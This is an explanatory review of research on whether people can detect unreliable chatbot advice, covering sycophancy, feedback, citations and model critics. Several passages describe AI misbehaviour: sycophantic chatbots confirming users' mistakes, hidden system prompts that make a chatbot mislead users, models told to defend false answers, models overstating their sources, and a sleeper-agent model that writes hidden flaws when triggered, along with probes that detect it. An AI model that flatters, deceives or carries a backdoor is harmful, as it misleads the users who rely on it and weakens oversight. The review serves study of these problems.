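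Bo and colleagues tested this with 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student tried to improve two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot that confirmed any misconceptions in the student's messages and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and about 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not measurably above zero.

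Even so, students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability. In interviews, 71% described no difference related to sycophancy, and half had noticed no difference at all. Students sensed that they had improved their programs less with the sycophantic chatbot, since they could run the programs and see the scores, but several blamed their own questions for the smaller improvement. One student rejected a correct explanation from the other chatbot, then rated that chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted them.

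The sample was small, and Bo and colleagues had built the sycophantic chatbot to confirm mistakes and encouraged the students to state their own theories. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code. A reader can therefore reduce the risk by asking "Who pays for a boiler repair?" without first giving an opinion, although they must notice that they have one.

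People can recognise strong sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be very sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. Trust was lower when a chatbot seemed obsequious but higher when it seemed excited, and uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust. A company that made its chatbot less flattering could therefore make it seem more trustworthy without making it more likely to correct users.

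### Whether people prefer it

People often rate advice as good when it agrees with them, especially about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people about personal conflicts. Some participants read replies from, or chatted with, an AI that endorsed what they had done, while for others the AI disapproved. People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted that AI more. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

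In the experiment where people discussed real conflicts from their own lives, those who got endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Some may have been right, since nobody had heard the other side. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being the person whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In one of these, some people believed that a human had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI rated it lower, but its reply influenced them just as much, so a general distrust of AI didn't protect them.

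Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different hidden instructions. They measured its accuracy on general-knowledge questions and on a separate set where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Hidden instruction | General-knowledge questions | Questions with pressure from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
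| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Put agreement first | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the four versions. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the version with no special instruction (3.73 compared with 4.26 out of 5). The discussions were about opinions, so these people weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. They may have disliked how that version disagreed, rather than the disagreement itself.

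However, making the chatbot more agreeable than usual didn't raise its ratings. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on test questions where a neutral model would agree about 50% of the time. People seem to mark a chatbot down for agreeing less than they are used to, but not to rate it higher for agreeing more. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

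In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Many people, then, chose the sycophantic chatbot for how the conversation felt, not because they mistook agreement for accuracy.

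This can still lead them to skip a check on the advice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. The effect was small, but a friend who knows both people in a quarrel is one of the few outside sources that could correct such advice.

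### When sycophantic advice still helps

An adviser can lean towards the user's view and still improve the user's decision. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI, some chatted with a version told to be more sycophantic, and some didn't chat with an AI.

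The ordinary AI was sycophantic, in that about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But among people who leaned in opposite directions, the gap between final choices was about a fifth smaller for those who used the AI than for those who had no AI. The AI also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen.

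With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning. The gap between people was about as wide as with no AI, so the extra sycophancy removed the narrowing. People also found this version slightly less useful and enjoyable, which fits the evidence that people want only so much agreement.

These results conflict less with the others than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, whereas Bo and Cheng compared it with advice that corrected or criticised people. A chatbot that gives two reasons for a choice and one against it may still help by mentioning something the user hadn't thought of, even if a less sycophantic one could help more. The type of decision probably matters too, since someone dividing money between two investments has less need to feel vindicated than someone describing a quarrel.

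Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn to expect some sycophancy and discount it. Their evidence is that AI advice narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly. But discounting all of a chatbot's agreement, like the general caution that a warning produces, can correct for an average slant without helping anyone tell which answers are wrong.

### Deliberately misleading advice

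Checking advice protects people least when someone has chosen the errors deliberately. Suppose a careless model gets 10% of its claims wrong, and a reader looks up 20 claims that are easy to check. The chance of finding no mistakes is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a clean result is good evidence that the model's error rate is below 10%. But an adviser that misleads on purpose can make false claims only where the reader can't check them. It will pass all 20 checks, and the reader will then trust it more on those claims, including the important ones.

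Such an adviser can also leave out the one fact that matters, such as the paracetamol in the lemon drink, without saying anything false. In the example with 1,000 answers, readers caught 66 of the older model's 100 errors because most were obvious. If all 100 had been subtle, readers would have caught 10.

Whoever sets up a chatbot may be the one misleading the user. A company that puts a model on its website can add a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. A garage could tell its chatbot to recommend a new part whenever the choice is close. A car owner would then read a reasonable argument for a new part and have no way of knowing that the garage had told the chatbot to favor one.

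Experiments on sycophancy suggest how easy this would be. In Naveed and Fain's tests, one hidden instruction cut accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 8.7% but hardly affected general knowledge, so a user who tried the chatbot on a few neutral questions would have noticed nothing. People who discussed policy with that version rated it about as highly as the ordinary one. The ratings and the accuracy came from different tasks, though, and people might have objected if they had seen it abandon a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their AI to be more sycophantic, people's ratings of its usefulness fell by only 0.07 points, even though the change removed most of the AI's effect on their choices.

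A model might also mislead users without being told to. The evidence on this is weaker, because researchers have usually produced the behaviour themselves to study it. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model misled people after researchers told it to deceive them subtly. This shows that a model can mislead people, but not how often one would do so unprompted.

In another experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes code with hidden flaws when a particular trigger appears in its instructions. A user who tested it without the trigger would find only ordinary code. Reading the code more carefully might not reveal the flaws, but researchers have had some success with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a model's internal activity. The probe picked out the sleeper agent's flawed code almost perfectly.

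Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained models, and it did little better than guessing. This may be because a model trained to win approval can produce a convincing wrong answer without any internal sign that the answer is wrong. A probe that detects planned deception may therefore miss errors that training has made persuasive by accident. Ordinary users can't run such a probe anyway, because it needs access to the model's internal activity.

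## Learning from results how far to trust an adviser

A person who can't read a weather chart can still notice that one forecaster is right more often than another. Similarly, a chatbot user who can't judge any single answer when it arrives may learn from the results over time how often the chatbot is right. Goldman valued track records for this reason. But the user needs *ground-truth feedback*, which means finding out afterwards, from a source other than the adviser, whether the advice was right.

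### Five conversations with one adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's trust changes over a short series of conversations. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it goes down). The students got 49% of the answers right, about what they would have got by guessing.

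Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", the model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and was right about half the time in every group. After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer. The second experiment repeated this with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

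| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students were clearly more willing to follow the adviser that had always been right than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

Some students would have switched anyway because they felt unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. The estimate falls from one half for a student with no confidence to zero for one who is certain. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. Even after students saw the adviser get four questions wrong in a row, they switched about 21 percentage points more often than this baseline.

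In their third experiment, which used a harder test, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. The chance baseline was about 3%. Some students had conversations with the adviser as before, while others saw only a hint, a single message giving the adviser's answer without reasons.

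| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong talked 48% of students out of a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 38% for the adviser that had always been right. This difference could be due to chance. Conversations were more persuasive than hints, but when students got feedback, the adviser's record mattered for both. Students may therefore have learned only whether the adviser's answer was a good or bad clue, without forming a closer relationship with the adviser.

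Feedback protected students from the adviser with the bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the one with the good record. That adviser talked 67% of students out of a correct answer with feedback, compared with 38% without. It had been right four times out of four, so the students had good reason to trust it, and then it gave them a false answer. A dishonest chess adviser could mislead a player in the same way, by giving good advice until the decisive move.

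Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out with high trust in a language model and then lose trust rather than gain it. The first two experiments fit this, although students without feedback already switched about 90% of the time, so their trust could not have risen much. The third experiment suggests that seeing an adviser proved right can also raise trust considerably when people start out confident in their own answers.

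For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults in the United States online. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both were told which answer to defend. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often didn't understand the correct answers they had to defend. One supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants may therefore have given them less credit for being right.

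### True claims, false claims and intent

People need feedback more if an adviser can defend false answers as convincingly as true ones. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded students 82% of the time when its final answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth, human advisers persuaded people of true answers much more often than false ones (65% compared with 33%). GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people of true answers and 63% of false ones, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

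Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only with people who were already confident. For a language model, the estimated advantage was about one percentage point when the person was 50% confident and 17 points when the person was 90% confident. The advantage arose mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to mislead. But people who were at least 90% confident in their answer were wrong 45% of the time, and people usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of.

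Rejecting a false claim also didn't make students distrust the adviser that had made it. Among students without feedback in the third experiment, the adviser won 81% of disagreements in the first four conversations when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Its record in those conversations had no clear effect on the fifth conversation. Perhaps students who kept their own answers weren't sure enough of them to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

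Students who did recognise a bad adviser couldn't tell why it was bad. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated the likelihood that its false statements were mistakes at an average of 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9. The reason affects what a user should do next, because an adviser that makes mistakes about physics may still be useful for recipes, while one instructed to mislead may be most dangerous on the subjects where it has seemed reliable.

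These experiments are a poor guide to how often people follow a chatbot in daily life. The participants in the first three were students at one American university. The researchers told them not to look anything up, chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and paid nothing for correct answers. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Ordinary chatbots aren't always wrong, and nobody normally tells them which answer to defend. The experiments without feedback used only GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The effect of feedback is better supported than the exact percentages, because it appeared again when the researchers assigned feedback at random.

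### Judging an adviser by agreement

Earlier experiments found that people can sometimes recognise a good adviser without feedback. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which Jones and colleagues describe, people estimated the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Dating the US constitution to 1450 shows that an adviser knows little history, and giving a range of nine centuries shows that the adviser is unsure. A chatbot's fluent argument for one of two answers contains neither clue.

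People can also use agreement as a clue. If a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability a, and they make their mistakes independently, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions with an adviser who is 90% accurate, and on 58% with one who is 60% accurate. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the figures are 66% and 54%. For someone who is guessing, both are 50%, so they learn nothing about the adviser from agreement. The people who most need advice therefore learn the least from agreement. Jones's students, who were right 49% of the time, could have learned almost nothing from it. The researchers also had the adviser agree with each student in exactly two of the first four conversations, so the students could not have judged it by how often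 it agreed with them.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people got to know two simulated advisers and then chose which to hear from. In one task, people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and were right 71% of the time. Without feedback, they chose an adviser that was 80% accurate over one that was 60% accurate in 57% of cases. In another task, people judged whether historical events happened before or after a given date, and were right 59% of the time. Without feedback, they had no clear preference for the more accurate adviser, but with feedback they chose it 67% of the time. Weaker knowledge may not be the only reason they failed to tell the advisers apart without feedback, because they had only 15 questions with each adviser in the history task, compared with 60 in the dots task.

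Jaquiery and Yeung also let people choose between an accurate adviser and one whose answers stayed close to their own. In the history task, they chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time with feedback and 49% of the time without it.

Agreement is a misleading sign of accuracy if the adviser shares the user's mistakes. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung compared an adviser who shared people's biases with an unbiased one and one with the opposite bias. People who got feedback placed the least trust in the adviser who shared their biases and the most in the one with the opposite bias. Without feedback, the pattern was very different. Similarly, someone who judges a sycophantic chatbot by agreement will trust it more and more without learning how accurate it is.

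### Learning which answers to trust

If a chatbot gives some sign of how sure it is, feedback can teach the user how reliable that sign is, as well as how often the chatbot is right on average. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch moving dots for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. People said whether they thought the AI was right, and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

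People quickly learned which of the AI's answers to accept. When high confidence was a sign that an answer was likely right, they accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in the first ten of 50 rounds, and 90% and 18% in the last ten. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, so they had not merely become more cautious. People also learned to correct for an overconfident AI, accepting 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% at the end.

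Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give its confidence. After each round, the person compares v with the result and adjusts both numbers. If the AI is overconfident, a lower b corrects for it. In another version of the experiment, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low, so people had to learn a negative w. Of these people, 44% didn't learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

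These were nearly ideal conditions for learning. People got 50 results in about nine minutes, all on the same task, with one clue that separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Chatbots don't usually show a confidence score, and few users get 50 clear results on the same kind of question.

### Where useful feedback exists

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in daily life may come late, have several possible causes, or never come at all.

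| Feedback | Example | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and clear | Code that runs or crashes | Whether it works on the cases tried |
| Delayed | A diet or an investment | Whether it turned out well, months or years later |
| Confounded | A job application | Very little from each result |
| Absent | A historical or moral question | Nothing about whether the answer was right |

Suppose a programmer thinks it equally likely that a chatbot's code works 95% of the time or only 50%. If the first program crashes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 95% rate from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose a job seeker thinks it equally likely that a chatbot's advice raises the chance of an interview from 10% to 15% or does nothing. One rejection lowers the probability that the advice helps only from 50% to 49%. Even ten rejections in a row lower it only to 36%, because most applications fail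 even with good advice. Most people don't send out enough similar applications to learn much.

One piece of advice can produce more than one kind of feedback. Code that works when first run may turn out much later to be insecure. An investor may learn after a year that a fund has risen, but that could be because the whole market rose. Comparing the fund with the market would help, though luck would still account for much of the difference.

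With credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after use, feedback can look clear and still be wrong, as when someone takes antibiotics for a cold and credits them with the recovery. A user who learns from many results like this becomes more confident but no better informed, which is more harmful than getting no feedback at all.

Users also see results mainly for the advice they follow. If a chatbot correctly says that a landlord must pay for a boiler repair, but the tenant ignores this and pays, the repair won't show the tenant that the chatbot was right. Someone who rejects most of a chatbot's advice can therefore misjudge its reliability for a long time.

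To be 95% sure that a chatbot is wrong less than 1% of the time, a user needs about 300 results without an error. After only 50, the error rate could still be almost 6%. That rate may be acceptable for recipes, but not for doses of medicine.

### From one subject to another

A user rarely has 300 results on one kind of question. Combining results from many kinds works only if a chatbot that is good at one kind is also good at the others. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that users need to know how reliable a tool is for their particular task but usually see only its average performance.

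He compares the tool to a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and between them it has to guess. If two-metre spans alternate with eight-metre spans, the average span is five metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, which makes the crossing safer but doesn't change that share. A test could avoid the misleading average by sampling questions in proportion to how often people ask them. It would still give one number for all the questions, and the user needs to know how reliable the next answer is.

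In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students exam questions from 25 subjects with advice from GPT-3.5, and showed them the correct answer after each question. Students gave more weight to the advice if earlier advice had been accurate. But those who knew the advice came from a chatbot misjudged its accuracy in 11 subjects, overestimating it in elementary mathematics and underestimating it in the other ten. Each student answered only 24 questions on average, or about one per subject, so they could hardly have learned these differences from results. They had to rely on what they already believed about computers, and probably expected them to be good at arithmetic.

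People also tend to expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected this even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who watched a robot succeed or fail at one task also changed their trust in it for different kinds of task, though by less.

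For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another question. In one example, people saw that a model, Llama 2, had correctly solved an economics problem about income and saving, and became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers. It got the sum wrong. In another example, the model kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

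Vafa and colleagues also used a program trained to predict people's answers to estimate how well people's expectations would match eight models' actual performance. GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight, but it had the worst score for users who needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, because its successes made people expect too much of it on other questions. The scores differed very little, however. Current models rarely fail at such simple sums, but people may still generalise in a similar way.

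In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then said how much they would pay to use the AI on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They offered 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, though one might expect people to be especially wary of a tool that fails at something easy.

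People offered only six cents less after five failures than after one. If they had expected the same success rate on the new diagrams and hadn't minded risk, their offers would have dropped by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. The comparison is rough because people had to write their own instructions for the AI and may have doubted that they could do it well.

### When the model changes

A user's record of past advice applies to the model that gave it, and companies replace models often. Someone who finds out in late 2026 whether investment advice from 2023 was good has learned about a model that few people still use. A company can also change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

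Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 between their third and fourth experiments, and the new model argued differently. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for false answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 gave up the false answer under questioning in 4.6% of these conversations, while GPT-5 never did.

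This removed a useful clue. Across all four experiments, the models abandoned a true answer in only one of 1,467 conversations, so a student whose adviser gave way could be almost certain that its original answer was false. A user who had learned this by using GPT-4.5 could keep pushing back against GPT-5 and never see it give way. The researchers had told both models to stick to their answers, so they may differ mainly in how well they followed instructions.

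An old record can also make a user too cautious. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about tax after it makes several mistakes won't find out if a new version answers correctly.

Users can test a new version of a model on questions whose answers they already know, but a short test detects only large changes. Suppose the old version was wrong on 2% of such questions. If the new version is wrong on 10%, it will make at least one error in 88% of 20-question tests. If it is wrong on 4%, it will make at least one error in 56% of them, but the old version would have done so in 33%. So neither an error nor a perfect score would show whether the model had become worse.

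## Sources, critics and debate as help with checking

A user who seldom learns how earlier advice turned out has to judge each new answer as it arrives. Developers have tried to make this easier by adding links, highlighting doubtful passages, having a second model criticise the first, and training models to write answers that people can follow. All of these aids leave some work to the user, and several rely on a model that can also be wrong.

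### Citations

Chatbots that search the web usually attach links to their answers. A link to the official leaflet for the lemon drink would greatly help the person with the cold, because the leaflet lists the paracetamol. But a link helps only if the page exists, supports the claim and comes from a reliable source, and if the reader opens it.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten systems. Some of the systems were chatbots with web search, and others were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed to open. The researchers looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all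 the links had probably never existed, though some may have been real because the archive doesn't save every page. The worst rate came from an agent that gave 113 links per question.

Broken links are the easiest failure to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests whether a link opens, and let three models use it to correct their answers. The share of links that the program confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. Readers can also find a broken link by clicking on it.

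Checking whether a cited page supports a claim takes longer than checking whether the link works. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, then used another model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

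These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a passage ended with a link, the researchers checked that page against every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the judging model was unsure. These choices don't as easily explain the difference between short and long searches. The linked pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could use its search tools only twice, but 17% when it could use them 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. A report that draws on more research may therefore contain more claims that its sources don't support.

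A model can also overstate what its sources show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing*. In one example, a model's report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones advised against permanently freezing the parts that matter for the old tasks, although its sources included evidence that freezing works. The researchers used a model to judge how far each main conclusion went beyond the cited pages. Across four sets of questions, it rated 25% to 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 as seriously overstated, compared with 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

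Models sometimes overstate what their sources show, partly because they often cite pages they haven't opened. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on snippets in search results, which can leave out qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full pages and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of seriously overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving them only the pages or only the instructions helped much less. To catch an overstated conclusion, a reader has to read beyond the sentence that supports it, and often has to read the other sources too.

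A page can support a model's claim and still be fraudulent. A shopper who asks where to buy a brand's shoes may get a working link to a site that offers those shoes but copies the real shop and steals card details. In November 2026 the company Podqi published tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about 151 brands, such as which websites sell them. The tests covered 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites impersonated real shops, revived defunct ones or sold counterfeits.

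Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky shop. The problem was most common with small brands and questions about regional websites. TechSpot had already reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of the shops Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's results.

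Podqi's chief executive advised shoppers to verify a site before entering card details, but a good copy of a shop's site looks like the original. The shopper needs to get the real address from somewhere else, such as an old receipt or the label in a pair of shoes. Opening the link and looking around would expose a dead or irrelevant page, but on a fake site it brings the shopper closer to losing money.

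Most people don't open the links to sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses browsing records and reports that people very rarely clicked on the sources in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems tested, at about 12%. Participants were still highly satisfied with the answers.

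In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States who use AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they check some of its answers. Reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods they named. This result is compatible with infrequent checking, because someone who checks one answer in 20 still checks some answers.

The number of links can also deter people from checking. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that answers from four AI search engines averaged nine citations, excluding answers with none. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), which covers mental health questions, the median was 10 to 12, but answers about medication averaged 44 because some had extremely long lists. At two minutes a page, checking 44 links would take almost an hour and a half. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred to see the relevant excerpt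 beside the claim. This makes checking quicker, but the reader then depends on the chatbot to choose an excerpt that includes any important qualifications.

### Highlighting doubtful words

If a chatbot marked the part of an answer most likely to be wrong, the reader could check that part and skip the rest. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this with people comparing cars (the work is included in a review by Blanchard and colleagues). People who searched with a language model decided faster than those who used an ordinary search engine, but when the model got a specification wrong, they often repeated the mistake. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured parts of the answers according to the model's confidence. People then spotted wrong information more often and chose more accurately, and the colours had little effect on most other measures.

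Highlighting helped much less with the logic questions in the study by Bo and colleagues, raising d′ only from about 0.26 to 0.36. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A car buyer who sees a highlighted cargo volume knows exactly which figure to look up, but a reader who sees a highlighted word in a logical argument still has to work out how to test the argument.

The colours usually come from the probability that the model assigned to each word, not the probability that the statement is true. A model may give "tablets" and "pills" similar probabilities, so either word would look doubtful even though the choice doesn't affect the advice. It may also assign a very high probability to a false figure that is common on the web. If the answer about the lemon drink never mentions its ingredients, there is no word to highlight.

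Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the text that was accurate or matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right.

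### Asking a second model

A second model can alert the user to an error by disagreeing with the first, but not if it makes the same mistake. In the next table, two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 of them wrong. Their errors are independent in the first column, while in the second, each model also gets wrong half of the questions the other misses.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
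|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 100 |
| First model's errors exposed by disagreement | 90 | 50 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

With shared errors, the models agree on 90% of the questions instead of 82%, but an answer they agree on is more than four times as likely to be wrong. A user who takes agreement as a sign of quality would find this pair more reassuring. A user who looked up only the answers on which the models disagreed would never check the 50 errors they share.

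Different language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compares more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Using the two best chatbots may therefore give a less independent check than using a good one and a mediocre one, although the mediocre one will raise more false alarms.

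Two chatbots that search the web may also find the same page. If a copied shop ranks high in the results, several chatbots may recommend it, and the shopper has in effect consulted one source. Asking the same model again adds even less. Disagreement is still useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the user then has to find the right answer some other way. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways to check an answer.

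### Model critics

A second model is more useful if it looks for a specific fault. If a chatbot's answer is that paracetamol tablets are safe to take with a certain drink, the reader can look up a criticism such as "the drink also contains paracetamol", but may have no way to choose between two chatbots that only disagree about whether to take the tablets.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes an early critic, a model trained to imitate criticisms that people had written of short summaries. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that a model could rate a summary as bad without being able to write down what was wrong with it. A critic that raises no objection may therefore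 still have information that would have warned the reader.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a critic for computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors then compared several criticisms of the same program and rated, among other things, whether each one caught the bug and whether it complained about problems that didn't exist. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic. Because the bug had been planted, raters knew of at least one real fault that a criticism should mention. This protects the training from the problem in Wen's experiments, where a model could earn approval simply by being convincing.

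The critic caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they were useful mainly for rejecting its false alarms.

False alarms become a bigger problem as advice improves. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, it will object to 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A programmer can often settle an objection by running the code, but a patient who can't judge the original advice may be unable to judge the objection either. Accepting every objection would mean rejecting 95 right answers.

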